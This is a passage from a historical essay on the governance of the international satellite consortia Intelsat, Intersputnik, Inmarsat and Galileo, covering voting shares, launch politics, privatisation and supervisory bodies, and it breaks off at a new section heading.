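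By November 1968, American officials had privately accepted that they would lose the veto. Doyle and Miller wrote that the United States could not get permanent arrangements that included one, because Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. They advised trading it for something of equal value, such as a guarantee that COMSAT would stay on for a number of years. They were not worried by a rule that no two members could block a decision, since the United States could almost always find two others unwilling to overrule it. They also recommended making the assembly look as important as possible "without taking the basic decision-making power from the Governing Body".

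The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969 with a welcome from Elliot Richardson, the acting secretary of state (*Intelsat Conference Public Relations*, 1969). Intelsat by then had more than 60 members, and each had one vote at the conference. American officials had considered asking for votes weighted by investment, but expected other members to resent it and to cite it as proof that the United States meant to dominate. The United States therefore had only one vote at the conference, despite its majority in Intelsat's committee, and needed the support of most members. The other members also needed American support, because a new agreement could not replace the old one without countries holding two-thirds of the shares.

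The first session ended in March without agreement, mainly because the two sides could not settle what to do about COMSAT. When delegates returned to Washington in early 1970, they still had not decided how the system would be managed, and COMSAT's magazine reported new proposals on the question (COMSAT, 1970). By then Intelsat had grown to 74 members, including Yugoslavia, the first from Eastern Europe.

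Japan and Australia broke the deadlock by jointly proposing a compromise. Both were outside the European bloc, and Washington had relied on their votes since 1964, so neither side could easily dismiss them as the other's agent. Under the settlement that followed, COMSAT would remain manager for a fixed period, and then Intelsat would manage itself. Delegates adopted the texts at a final session in the spring of 1971, and the texts opened for signature on 20 August, exactly seven years after the interim agreements.

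The definitive agreements would lapse if the treaty did not take effect within eighteen months, and in early December 1972 many governments had still not ratified it. Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and others did so that month, and the agreements came into force on 12 February 1973, eight days before the deadline.

### What the definitive agreements changed

The terms below come from the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), set against those of 1964.

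| | Interim agreements | Definitive agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the satellites | The members jointly | Intelsat, as a legal body in its own right |
| Basis of shares | Forecast telephone traffic | Actual use |
| Largest member's vote | 61% at the start | No more than 40% |
| Major decisions | Largest member plus 12.5 points | Two-thirds of votes, from at least four governors; or all governors but three |
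| Can the largest member block alone? | Yes | No, it needs three others |
| Forum with equal votes | None | Assembly of Parties and Meeting of Signatories |
| Manager | COMSAT, with no end date | COMSAT until February 1979, then Intelsat's own staff |
| Equal bids for a contract | Spread work in line with shares | Choose so as to stimulate worldwide competition |
| Separate international systems | No set procedure | Consultation, then a recommendation |

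The Board of Governors took over from the old committee and kept the important powers, including budgets, contracts, satellite design and prices. It was to have about twenty governors, each representing a member or group with a large enough share. Any five small members from the same region could also claim a governor regardless of their shares, up to five such governors in all. This helped countries that had previously needed a dozen partners, although their governor still cast only the votes their shares carried.

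A member's vote depended on its international traffic and on any domestic traffic that crossed the sea or another serious natural barrier. The rule counted calls from California to Hawaii but not calls between two ordinary inland cities. If a member's traffic entitled it to more than 40 percent of the vote, the other governors divided the excess equally. If COMSAT had been due 50 percent on a board with twenty other governors, each of them would have gained half a percentage point. That gain would have mattered much more to a governor with 1 percent of the vote than to the British governor, who had a larger share.

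A proposal could pass with two-thirds of the votes, provided at least four governors supported it, or with the support of all but three governors, however few votes they held. The second route ended the American veto. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still keep a proposal from reaching two-thirds, but it needed three allies to stop the rest of the board from passing it by the second route. This was almost exactly what the Europeans had asked for in 1968, since three members could no longer prevent a decision or impose one. To block a proposal, the Americans needed only one more ally than under the rule their own officials had said they could live with.

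The Assembly of Parties stood above the board. Every government had one vote in it, and substantive decisions required a two-thirds majority. COMSAT had refused such a meeting in 1964. The assembly met every two years and could amend the treaty, confirm or reject the board's choice of chief executive, and judge proposals for separate systems, but on general policy it could only make recommendations. Amendments then had to be ratified, either by two-thirds of the states if they together held two-thirds of the shares, or by 85 percent of the states regardless of shares, so here too nearly all the states acting together could overrule a large owner.

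The Meeting of Signatories was for the organisations that funded Intelsat, such as COMSAT and the national post offices. They met every year, again with one vote each, and made general rules for approving ground stations, dividing up capacity and setting prices. They acted on the board's recommendation, so the board had usually defined the question before they voted.

COMSAT's removal as manager took six years. At first the company worked under a contract directly for the board, alongside a secretary general who handled other business and kept the board informed. The secretary general had no authority over COMSAT, but could send someone to its major contract negotiations to "observe, but not participate in" them. Meanwhile, the board had to study how Intelsat should run itself, with reports from at least three management consultants from different parts of the world. A director general was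 to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for about the last two years of its contract. Even then, the treaty required him to contract out technical work as far as practicable, and COMSAT was free to compete for it.

In other respects the members had gained less. Intelsat's headquarters stayed in Washington. Contracts still went to the best bid, and when bids were equal, members were no longer entitled to work in proportion to their shares. A member that left could seek a financial settlement but could not take a satellite with it. The agreements also did not guarantee launches, which still came from the United States.

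### Article XIV and the launch promise

The treaty's preamble kept the aim of a single global system, but Article XIV allowed members to set up separate systems after consulting Intelsat. The consultation required depended on the system's purpose. For domestic telephone or television service, the board checked only that the satellite would not interfere with Intelsat's radio frequencies or orbital positions. For international service, the proposal went to the assembly, which also considered whether it would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm" or hinder direct links between members. Satellites built solely for national security were exempt.

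Specialised services, such as navigation for ships and aircraft, had to pass only the technical check. The Americans had wanted a definition of public telecommunications broad enough to include them, but the final text left them out (Sebesta, 1996, *The Aeronautical Satellite System*). European airlines flew more than half the aircraft crossing the Atlantic, and European planners saw a chance to enter this field at the same time as the Americans.

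In every case Intelsat had six months to answer, and its answer was only a recommendation. The United States had wanted the answer to be binding but lost. But a European satellite also needed a rocket, and the United States could set its own conditions for selling one.

The United States was then trying to interest Europe in helping to build the space shuttle. NASA asked for at least 10 percent of the cost, or about $1 billion over ten years. Europe's chief negotiator, Belgian minister Théo Lefèvre, pointed out that a European rocket would cost about the same, and Europe could not afford both. If it gave up the rocket, it needed to know that it could buy American launches. In October 1970, senior State Department official U. Alexis Johnson told him that, if Europe joined the programme, the United States would launch any satellite on which Intelsat had made no negative finding, regardless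 of how the United States had voted.

The Europeans understood this to mean that a satellite was safe unless two-thirds of the assembly opposed it. Among 77 members, 26 friendly votes would have been enough. COMSAT's president, Joseph Charyk, objected in December. Johnson replied in January 1971, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, that a satellite's sponsors would have to win two-thirds of the assembly and that falling short would count as a negative finding. This new interpretation raised the number of votes Europe needed from 26 to 52. Johnson added that there was "only the remotest possibility" of reaching two-thirds against American opposition. Washington would therefore control the outcome in practice, and the vote, though advisory under the treaty, would be decisive for anyone who needed an American rocket.

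Johnson told Charyk in a covering note that he had "used the language which you passed to my office yesterday", with slight revisions. The members had long complained that they could not distinguish COMSAT as manager from the American government. Now the manager of their consortium had supplied the wording of an American policy that made it harder for them to build a competitor.

In September 1971 Johnson dropped the link with the shuttle, but not the two-thirds rule. The two sides then argued about the area that the European satellite would serve. The Europeans wanted it to stretch from Iceland to North Africa and the eastern Mediterranean. The Americans would support telephone service within Europe but objected to anything more than television outside it, and in June 1972 they rejected the larger area altogether. In a statement that October, President Nixon promised to launch peaceful satellites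 that were consistent with international agreements. European officials concluded that Intelsat's recommendations had become binding in practice, while American officials thought the statement left them plenty of room to be flexible.

### How far American policy produced Ariane

In July 1973 European ministers agreed to build a new rocket, later called Ariane. Historians and participants disagree about how much the United States influenced the decision. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says Washington wanted to keep Europe from building satellites that would compete with American ones. André Lebeau, a former head of the French space agency, argues that Europe could never have decided to build Ariane if the Americans had sold Symphonie its two launches without special conditions. The American historian John Logsdon argues only that American reluctance strengthened those Europeans,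 above all in France, who already wanted a rocket.

Venditti (2019) gives more weight to the market, arguing that European countries had to pool their resources because they could not compete separately in an aerospace industry dominated by American firms. What scientists and engineers thought feasible also limited ministers' choices. On this account, Europe had reason to build a rocket regardless of what NASA said about Symphonie.

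Logsdon's version best fits the record of who supported the rocket. France and Belgium had always supported it, and France had been building rockets for its nuclear missiles since before Intelsat existed, so American launch policy cannot explain their position. Britain had favoured buying American launches since 1966, and West Germany lost interest in a European rocket after the Europa II failure. France had to win over these two governments, and the American conditions gave it an argument. In late 1971 the European space organisation had agreed to prefer European rockets only if they cost no more than 125 percent of the alternative, but to drop that limit if the United States refused a launch. Every new American condition made a costly European rocket easier to defend.

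But that argument was only part of the reason for the decision. The deal of July 1973 also gave West Germany the lead role in Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the American shuttle, and gave Britain a maritime communications satellite. Without these, the unreliability of the American supplier might not have persuaded either country to pay for a French-led rocket. Still, the bargaining went on until the last moment, so Lebeau may be right that the decision was close enough that two unconditional American launches would have prevented it.

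### What gave the members leverage

The promise of renegotiation was the most visible of the members' three possible sources of bargaining power. It obliged the United States to call a conference, where each country had one vote. But it could not have forced a concession by itself, because the interim agreements would have continued if the talks had failed.

Members with growing traffic could claim larger shares once shares were based on use, a principle that the United States itself had proposed. But growing traffic gave them little leverage, because a country that sent more of its calls through Intelsat each year had more to lose by leaving, unless it had another way to send them.

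European technology offered the prospect of an alternative, although Europe still had neither a working communications satellite nor a rocket to launch one when the conference ended in 1971. American officials took the prospect seriously. In 1966 NASA's head of international affairs warned that Europe might direct its whole space effort towards competing with the United States and seriously disrupt Intelsat. That November Edward Welsh, of the president's space council, predicted that the international system would break up if regional systems developed outside Intelsat. These fears led to the softer launch policy of 1967, and they probably help to explain why officials had given up on the veto by the following year.

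The threat worked because the United States had founded Intelsat to win credit around the world, and it needed the other members for that. A network that Europe had left, or that developing countries saw as an American club, would win much less. For the same reason, countries with no satellite industry and little traffic gained an assembly, reserved seats and a guaranteed minimum share. Although they had no means of building a rival system, the United States needed them as members to call Intelsat global.

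## What happened to Intelsat after the reform

The agreements that took effect in February 1973 capped the American vote in Intelsat at 40 percent, but within about a decade the cap no longer mattered. Each country's share depended on how much it used the satellites, and other countries' use grew faster than America's. By the mid-1980s COMSAT had 24 percent of the votes, according to *The New Cable-TV Act*. GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), an audit for Congress, puts COMSAT's stake at 21.8 percent in July 2001, when Intelsat became a private company.

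| Year | Members | American share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 19 | 61.0 |
| 1969 | more than 60 | 53 |
| 1983–85 | 109 | 24 |
| 2001 | 143 | 21.8 |

COMSAT was still by far the largest owner, with 24 percent. India's overseas telephone company was second in 2001 with 5.4 percent, followed by France Telecom with 4.2. But proposals needed a two-thirds vote on the Board of Governors, so the Americans could no longer block one without allies who held more than another nine percent. COMSAT had also handed management to Intelsat's own staff in 1979, as the treaty required.

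Comsat had begun to look for business outside Intelsat well before that. Shifflet describes how it set up a subsidiary, Comsat General, to sell satellite service inside the United States, and told regulators it would invest $250 million over three or four years. By comparison, all Intelsat's members together had $232 million invested in the global system in 1971.

### Satellites and rockets

Intelsat's suppliers changed more slowly than its members' voting shares. Pelton, who moved from COMSAT to Intelsat's staff in the 1970s, recalls that Intelsat kept buying satellites from American manufacturers such as Hughes, TRW and Ford Aerospace into the 1980s. European firms won contracts for ground stations, control facilities and parts of satellites. Pelton gives no percentages, so it is unclear how far American industry's share of Intelsat's spending fell from its early-1970s level of 92 percent.

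The American monopoly on launches lasted until October 1983, when a European Ariane rocket first put an Intelsat satellite into orbit. The reform's rule on stimulating competition could have no effect while only one country was selling launches. European governments paid for Ariane themselves, outside Intelsat, but Intelsat helped by being a customer worth competing for. Pelton traces the creation of Arianespace, which sells Ariane launches, to the hope of selling them to Intelsat.

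The members did well as users. Intelsat charged $64,000 a year for a telephone circuit in 1965 and $10,000 by the early 1980s, about 7 percent of the original price after inflation. Calls between South America and Africa could go directly instead of through rich countries' cables. Callers got less of the saving, because most of Intelsat's owners were telephone monopolies. Pelton says these monopolies used the cheaper circuits to subsidise their other services, and that many poor countries kept international calls expensive because the calls earned hard currency.

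### Regional systems

Under the new treaty, a member could build its own system and stay in Intelsat. Forethought names Palapa, Eutelsat and Arabsat as the main regional competitors of the 1980s. Their owners all controlled a system but differed in how much they still relied on American suppliers.

Indonesia, a country of thousands of islands, began Palapa in 1976 as a domestic satellite network and later leased capacity to its neighbours. Hughes built the first satellites and NASA launched them. Indonesia could now decide what to build and what to charge at home without asking other Intelsat members, but the US government could still have stopped it from replacing a satellite.

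Arabsat belonged to the states of the Arab League. A French company built its first two satellites, with Ford Aerospace as a major partner. In 1985, Ariane launched one and the American space shuttle launched the other, so Arabsat could at least turn to the other launcher if one became unavailable.

European telephone administrations founded Eutelsat in 1977. European companies built its first satellite, and Ariane launched it in June 1983. Only this group had both a satellite industry and a rocket, and developing them had taken years and a great deal of public money. Eutelsat therefore avoided the American launch conditions that France and West Germany had accepted for Symphonie.

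### Intersputnik: equal votes on Soviet satellites

The Soviet Union and its allies founded a rival to Intelsat in 1971. Moscow had denounced Intelsat as a capitalist venture run for American business. According to a CIA paper, the Soviets hinted at a socialist system in which every member would have equal representation and power. Moscow also had a more practical reason to stay out of Intelsat, where its share would have been only about 1.5 percent, according to Shifflet.

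Intelsat's rival, Intersputnik, kept the promise of equal votes by giving each member one vote on its governing board, whatever the member's share of the capital. If the board cannot agree unanimously, it needs a two-thirds majority (Intersputnik's *Board*). No Intelsat agreement ever gave members equal votes on the body that made its main decisions.

The founding treaty, in JAXA's *Agreement on the Establishment of the Intersputnik*, let the organisation own its satellites or lease them from members that had them, which only the Soviet Union did. Until the end of 1973, members were to use their own ground stations to experiment with channels that the Soviet Union provided free on its satellites.

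If every other member had voted against the Soviet Union on a policy question, they would have won easily, and the decision would have formally bound the Soviet Union. But it could have switched off the channels, leaving the other members with ground stations and no satellites to use them with. The Americans in 1964 had held both the votes and the rockets. The Soviet Union lost little by giving up the votes, because it was the only supplier. Equal votes protect members against decisions they dislike, but don't secure their access to satellites if the only state that has them withdraws them.

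Under an arrangement for the "hotline" between Moscow and Washington, the Soviet Union and the United States each agreed to build a ground station for the other's satellites. The Soviet Union became a user of Intelsat without owning a share, and *Soviet Space Cooperation with Intelsat* reports that it showed no interest in full membership until 1985. It had no vote, but it did not depend on Intelsat, because it could have carried its traffic on its own satellites.

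Intersputnik still exists and has 25 member countries, according to APSCC's *Intersputnik*. It now sells capacity on satellites owned by most of the world's commercial operators.

### The United States abandons the single system

For two decades the United States had defended a single global system against European doubts. Then American companies asked to compete with it. The US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, records in an account kept by JAXA that Orion applied in March 1983 and that four more companies, the last of them PanAmSat, followed by the end of May 1984. Banks that paid high prices for international data links supported competition, and the government was breaking up AT&T's telephone monopoly at home.

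The Reagan administration held the applications back while it argued over policy. Reagan settled the question on 28 November 1984, when he determined that separate international satellite systems were "required in the national interest" (*Presidential Determination No. 85-2*, Reagan Library, 1984). He also told officials to consult Intelsat, as the treaty required, about any system the regulator approved.

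Intelsat could recommend against a member's plans for separate satellites, but it could not block them. The Europeans had wanted this freedom for their own satellites. In 1984 the same rule let the United States license competitors to Intelsat regardless of what the other members thought, even though it held less than a quarter of the votes.

Washington opened only part of the market at first. The new systems could not connect to public telephone networks, because ordinary calls brought in most of Intelsat's money and the regulator wanted to protect that "core" revenue (JAXA). Congress also required that a new system avoid significant economic harm to Intelsat and that at least one foreign authority have agreed to its use (IP Mall). The ban on telephone connections was hard to police, because a company could send a call by private satellite to its own office switchboard abroad and pass it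 from there into the public network.

PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988, on an Ariane rocket. Fibre-optic cables took even more business from Intelsat. Telephone calls between busy pairs of countries had once been Intelsat's main business, but by the 1990s cables were carrying them, and Intelsat turned to other services and to places without cables.

### Privatisation

Competitors complained that Intelsat paid little tax and had immunity from lawsuits. Many of its owners were state telephone companies that decided which satellite firms could enter their own markets. According to *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker, 2005), Intelsat's managers and some members thought an organisation of more than 100 governments made decisions too slowly to compete. In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would become a private company.

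In March 2000 Congress passed the ORBIT Act, which required the new company to give up its governmental privileges, keep its board largely independent of the former members and sell shares to the public. Congress could not order an international organisation to do any of this, so it told the American regulator to consider whether Intelsat had complied before licensing it to serve the United States, the largest single source of its traffic. The European Commission warned in August 2000 that the law might conflict with American trade commitments and that Europe might bring a complaint. GAO found that no dispute followed, because Intelsat did what the Act required.

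On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and nearly all its money and debts to a company in Bermuda. The members received shares in proportion to their investment, and former members held 86.1 percent of the company on the first day. In December 2003 the regulator warned that it would revoke the company's American authorisations if the public sale did not happen on time. Congress later dropped that requirement on condition that the former members' stake shrank substantially, and in January 2005 four private investors bought the whole company.

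The members could therefore leave with money, which the 1964 agreement had not promised them, but none left with a satellite. The new owners had the company borrow heavily, and in 2006 it bought PanAmSat, the competitor that Reagan's decision had allowed into the market. Intelsat later went bankrupt, and SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, took it over in July 2025.

### The duty to serve poor countries

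Intelsat had charged every member the same price for the same kind of service. A circuit costs more per call on a quiet route than on one across the North Atlantic, so busy routes helped to pay for quiet ones. This arrangement broke down when rivals offered lower prices on the busy routes. Intelsat had to match them, and its rules then required the same cut for poor countries, which had no other supplier. Poor countries gained in the short run, but the subsidy that rich members were funding now came from revenue that competition threatened. Forethought gives this as a main reason why rich members stopped supporting the organisation.

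Some poor countries depended on Intelsat as much as before, but now had no vote and no governor on its board. GAO found in 2004 that Intelsat was the only satellite provider in certain countries because they had too little traffic to attract others.

Their protection was a new contract, the Public Services Agreement, in which the company made three promises in return for the satellites: to maintain worldwide coverage, to serve "lifeline" customers in poorly connected countries, and to give everyone access without discrimination. The old treaty organisation continued under the name ITSO, with the task of making the company keep these promises. According to ITSO's *Chairman Document Combining All Terms of Reference* (2025), Conny Kullman signed for both sides. He was ITSO's director general until moments after signing, then became the company's chief executive.

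The agreement contains no penalties. If the company breaks a promise, ITSO can take it to arbitration, but ITSO's budget comes from the company. In 2019 the company stopped paying. ITSO began arbitration with a reserve of about $620,000, and some member states lent it money to keep going. The company's bankruptcy halted the case before a ruling. The company's lawyers argued that the agreement was an ordinary contract, which a bankrupt company may abandon. They did not succeed, but nobody ruled on the point, so a future owner could make the same argument.

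By October 2025, the special contract for lifeline customers had ended at least three years earlier. The general promise to serve them remains, and ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) calls for new measures to put it into practice. ITSO could not determine whether the company had kept its promises in 2025 because the company provided too little information (ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026)). Relations have improved under SES, which has agreed to fund ITSO until the end of its 2028 financial year. That makes supervision possible again, though ITSO still cannot fine the company.

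ITSO's one substantial source of leverage is the orbital positions and radio frequencies that Intelsat's members built up together. ITSO (2026) explains that, under a treaty amendment in force since 2017, if the company gives up, misuses or loses these, they may go only to firms that sign a similar agreement. But the United States and Britain, not ITSO, issue the licences, because Intelsat's positions are registered through them. When SES bought Intelsat, the American regulator confirmed that the old promises still applied. The poorest members' best hope of enforcing those promises is therefore a decision by the United States, whose dominance the reform was meant to reduce.

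### Whether the reform or the rivals gave members their freedom

In the early 1980s a member government could reasonably have concluded that the reform had worked. The United States could neither pass nor block a proposal alone, an international staff ran the system, and the price of a circuit had fallen sharply. The treaty also gave members the right to build regional systems without leaving Intelsat, which Indonesia, the Arab states and Europe all used. The reform therefore deserves some credit for these alternatives.

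Voting power explains much less about supply, since larger voting shares in Intelsat would not have provided a second supplier of rockets. Votes also did not protect the single system when the US government lost interest in it. By 1984 American companies wanted to compete, and the government put their interests ahead of those of an organisation it had defended for twenty years. The end of the Cold War made winning friends through satellites less valuable, but it came too late to explain the 1984 decision.

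The United States did not close Intelsat by itself, however. Other rich members had cables and satellites of their own, and little reason to keep subsidising quiet routes. Only the poorer members had much to lose, and there were enough of them to block the treaty amendments, which needed two-thirds of the assembly and could have been defeated by 48 of the 143 governments. The poorer members accepted the Public Services Agreement instead. A veto would have preserved the old Intelsat but not the rich countries' traffic, which paid for the service the poorer members wanted to save.

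France, a founding member of Intelsat with a rocket industry, still depends on Intelsat 18 to serve its overseas territories. In October 2026 it was warning about the satellite's future after December of that year, according to Belzamine's *La France défend le maintien de la couverture satellitaire mondiale*. France Telecom once owned 4.2 percent of Intelsat.

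## Consortia that admitted a rival: Inmarsat and Galileo

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, where it would have had very few votes, but in 1976 it signed the treaty for Inmarsat, the International Maritime Satellite Organization, on much better terms. Inmarsat borrowed most of its structure from Intelsat and was set up to provide ships with telephone, telex and distress calls. When the treaty took effect in July 1979, the United States, the Soviet Union and China were all members. A generation later, the European Union admitted China to Galileo, its satellite navigation system. The Soviet Union remained in Inmarsat until the Soviet state dissolved, but China's part in Galileo ended within about five years.

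### Shares and votes in Inmarsat

Inmarsat set shares by use, as Intelsat had done since 1973, but a call from a ship has no obvious home country. The United Nations' *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization (INMARSAT)* (1979) credited half of each call to the country whose flag the ship flew and half to the country on land where the call began or ended. A state with many ships and few international telephone calls therefore got a far larger share than it would have in Intelsat, and the Soviet Union had one of the world's largest merchant fleets.

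Until there was real traffic to measure, Inmarsat's members used a list of agreed shares. The United States had 17 percent, Britain 12, the Soviet Union (with Ukraine and Byelorussia) 11, Norway 9.5 and Japan 8.45. A report to the French Senate in its 1978–79 session noted that France's 3.5 percent reflected the expected needs of its merchant fleet. The report also pointed out that Inmarsat, unlike Intelsat, included most of the socialist states. Shares later changed with use and membership, and by the mid-1980s the United States had 23 percent and the Soviet Union 14, according to Downing's *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication*.

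Inmarsat's main decisions were made by a council of 22 representatives. Eighteen represented the members or groups with the largest investment shares. The other four were chosen by an assembly in which each state had one vote, taking developing countries into account. Substantive decisions needed the support of a majority of the representatives, who also had to hold two-thirds of the votes, which were allocated by investment share. No member could cast more than 25 percent of the votes unless it had offered its excess share to the others and none had accepted.

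Neither superpower could block a decision alone under these rules. The Soviet Union and its allies on the list (Poland, East Germany, Bulgaria and Cuba) together had less than 14 percent, so the Western members could easily outvote them. The United States and Britain together had about 29 percent and needed another sizeable member to reach a third. By the mid-1980s the two superpowers together had 37 percent, enough to block a decision. Inmarsat did not copy Intelsat's rule that nearly all the governors could overrule the largest owners regardless of shares, so a few big members could stop a proposal however many small members supported it.

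Inmarsat had its own staff from the start, under a director general whom the council appointed and could dismiss. It was based in London, and its headquarters agreement with the British government came into force in February 1980. Under the convention, the host state registered Inmarsat's radio frequencies with the International Telecommunication Union. The Soviet Union thus joined a consortium whose largest owner, an American company, did not manage the system, and whose headquarters were outside the United States.

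### American satellites and a Soviet ground station

The convention let Inmarsat lease satellites instead of owning them, and Inmarsat began by leasing American ones. *The Inmarsat system* describes a first phase that relied on the three Marisat satellites over the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans. Hughes had built them for COMSAT, the American member of both Intelsat and Inmarsat, and they had been in orbit since 1976. They also carried separate channels for the US Navy. European Marecs satellites followed from 1981, developed from the maritime satellite that Britain had obtained in the 1973 bargain over Ariane.

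Soviet ships could use Inmarsat whether or not the Soviet Union joined, because the system was open to ships of all nations and its council could not discriminate by nationality. But a ground station normally had to be on a member's territory and belong to that member or its companies. Once the Soviet station at Odessa was finished in 1983, Soviet ships within range of the satellites it used could call home without their calls going through a Western exchange.

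Membership also gave Soviet organisations access to technical information, within limits. Any firm in a member country could use inventions made with Inmarsat's money, free of charge, for Inmarsat's own satellites and stations. But the convention allowed Inmarsat to hire contractors whose national laws restricted what they could disclose, and the council could waive the disclosure rules in particular cases. An American manufacturer could therefore win a contract without having to hand its designs to a Soviet co-owner.

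The Soviets also hoped to earn money from the consortium. In July 1983, Downing reports, they offered to launch an Inmarsat satellite on their Proton rocket for about $24 million, compared with $28 million for an American launch and $30 million for a French one. If the first launch failed, they would provide a second at half price. The CIA thought Moscow wanted hard currency, prestige and access to its customers' technology from such sales. Proton joined Inmarsat's list of candidate rockets, but for a decade it launched nothing for the organisation.

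Every Western satellite contained American parts, so the US government could in effect veto its launch from Soviet territory by refusing an export licence. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia Rockets Rising* (1993) reports that Russian space firms came close to signing launch contracts at least four times but failed to get American permission. President George H. W. Bush finally granted a licence, and in April 1993 Inmarsat bought a launch on Russia's Proton rocket for $36 million plus expenses. This was the first contract to launch a Western-built satellite commercially on a Russian rocket, and the licence covered only that deal. Inmarsat put one of its four new satellites on Proton and divided the other three between American and European rockets.

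By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the launch site at Baikonur was in Kazakhstan. A further agreement between the American, Russian and Kazakh governments, *Technological Safeguards Associated with the Launch of the INMARSAT-3 Satellite* (1994), covered every phase of the work to prevent either side's sensitive technology from leaking to the other. Russian engineers launched the satellite in 1996 under rules meant to stop them from learning how it worked, even though their country partly owned it. Through its share, the Soviet Union had gained good service and a say in running it, but no power to override another member's export law.

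### What counted as peaceful use

The convention required Inmarsat to act "exclusively for peaceful purposes" but did not specify whether a warship could use the system to telephone its base. It exempted members' separate national security satellites from the duty to consult Inmarsat, so a navy could build its own system for fighting without asking the other owners.

For years Inmarsat took a fairly strict view of what counted as "peaceful" use. Its general counsel, Auckenthaler (1995), explained in *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* that a ship involved in armed conflict could use the system only for distress, safety and other humanitarian calls. The US government read "peaceful" more loosely, as meaning non-aggressive, so that a navy could also use the satellites when acting in self-defence. The Washington lawyer Gantt (2003) suggested in *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"*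 that navies' use of Inmarsat supported the American interpretation. This is weak support, since warships in peacetime could use the system under either reading.

By 1995 Inmarsat had relaxed its rule to let forces acting under the authority of the United Nations Security Council use the satellites even while fighting. The exception suited a body with both Washington and Moscow among its owners. Each had a veto in the Security Council, so neither could use the exception for a war that the other was determined to block there.

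The dispute never threatened the consortium, probably because the system had limited value in battle. IT Law Wiki's *International Maritime Satellite Corporation* quotes a passage that describes the system as suitable for routine traffic and for crises, but not resistant enough to jamming for tactical use. Both superpowers had military satellites for directing battles.

### How Inmarsat became a company

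Inmarsat's members broke it up for commercial reasons. In the early 1990s, several American firms were planning handheld satellite phones. Inmarsat wanted to compete, but its own version would cost nearly $3 billion. Its rules required members to contribute in proportion to their shares and gave them unlimited liability for its debts, and some members refused these terms. The United States was licensing the rival firms and did not want Inmarsat to use its tax exemptions and legal immunities against them. In May 1994, the council moved the project into a separate company, in which Inmarsat would buy no more than 15 percent.

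A plan for navigation satellites also failed. Inmarsat's council rejected it in early 1996 because many members would not put more capital into the existing structure, according to the Inmarsat lawyer Sagar (1998), in *The Privatization of Inmarsat*. Aviation Week's *Comsat torpedoes Inmarsat plan for navigation satellites* instead reports that COMSAT blocked a plan for satellites built by Hughes, apparently because the US government wanted civil aircraft to rely solely on GPS, its own navigation system. If both describe the same decision, both may be right, since COMSAT could have sustained a veto more easily when other members were reluctant to pay. Either way, Inmarsat, the world's only jointly owned mobile satellite system, whose members included Russia and China, would not provide an alternative to GPS.

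Sagar describes a long argument over privatisation in which many smaller countries wanted to keep the treaty organisation. The council was deadlocked for some months in 1997. In April 1998 the assembly agreed to transfer the business to companies under English law, and the change took place a year later. Members exchanged their investment shares for ordinary shares. No investor could hold more than 15 percent, except COMSAT, which could keep its 22 percent for the time being. The board could have up to fifteen directors, three of whom had to come from smaller shareholders or developing countries.

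The treaty organisation survived as a supervisor, as Intelsat's later did. The company's contract with it, in the International Mobile Satellite Organization's *Russian Text of the Public Services Agreement* (2024), requires the company to provide distress services, avoid discrimination and respect peaceful purposes. Armed forces nevertheless became regular customers. In 2023 the American company Viasat bought Inmarsat, which had begun on leased American satellites.

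### China buys into Galileo

A navigation satellite broadcasts the time from an atomic clock. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive to calculate its distance from the satellite. With four satellites, it can calculate its position in three dimensions and correct the error in its own cheaper clock. Both delivery vans and missiles use this calculation to navigate.

The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. European governments wanted a system that the US could not degrade or switch off, and in 2002 the EU and the European Space Agency (ESA) set up a temporary body, the Galileo Joint Undertaking, to develop one. They expected private companies to operate the system later and pay part of the cost. Outside partners could also bring money and customers, and China offered a lot of both.

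In October 2003, China signed an agreement to take part in Galileo. It pledged €200 million, including about €70 million for the development phase, towards a system then expected to cost more than €3 billion. The rest of the pledge was for building and launching the full set of satellites, a phase that the EU eventually paid for without China. China therefore spent at most about a third of what it had promised, and most of that went to Chinese contractors.

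China's National Remote Sensing Centre received a seat in the Joint Undertaking, and several Chinese state firms founded a company, China Galileo Industries, to handle the work. The first contracts, in July 2005, were for a fisheries application, location-based services, and a study of how the upper atmosphere distorts the signals over China. Others dealt with search and rescue. Chinese firms would be better prepared to sell Galileo receivers as a result, but China learned little about building the most sensitive parts of a navigation system.

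The EU never offered China a role in Galileo's encrypted signal or security decisions. Galileo has an open signal that anyone can use and an encrypted one, the Public Regulated Service, for police, emergency services and armed forces. The encrypted signal is harder to jam or imitate, and governments can keep it running when they deny the open signal to an enemy. China had no access to it and no part in designing its security. Under an EU decision of July 2004, the member states' governments, acting through the Council of the EU, would instruct the operator if the system threatened their security or was itself threatened, and China had no vote on those instructions.

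The United States objected to Europe's first plan for Galileo's signals, which overlapped with a new military GPS signal. Under that plan, American forces could not have jammed Galileo in a war zone without harming their own navigation. In June 2004 the EU agreed to a different design that kept the signals apart. The United States had the leverage to obtain this concession without a seat in Galileo because Europe's armed forces already relied on its GPS system.

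### Full EU ownership

The planned private operator was a group of eight companies, including the newly privatised Inmarsat. They could not agree among themselves or with the EU about who would bear the risk if Galileo failed to earn enough, and the negotiations collapsed in 2007. The EU decided to pay the whole cost from its own budget and set aside €3.4 billion. A regulation of July 2008 made the EU the owner of everything built under the programme.

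China lost its seat when the Galileo Joint Undertaking closed at the end of 2006 and an EU agency took over the work without giving China a place on its board. China put its effort into its own system, BeiDou. It had launched the first BeiDou satellites in 2000, and the system achieved global coverage in 2020.

Galileo's private operator failed because companies feared losing money, not because of China. The EU could then have offered China a place in the new arrangements but chose not to. By that time European governments had been through a bitter dispute with Washington over whether to lift their arms embargo on China, and had kept it in place. China had little reason to fight for its seat, since years of membership had brought it mostly peripheral work. Even if relations had been good, a European takeover would probably have reduced China's role, because money from the EU budget came with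 EU control.

### Britain loses its place

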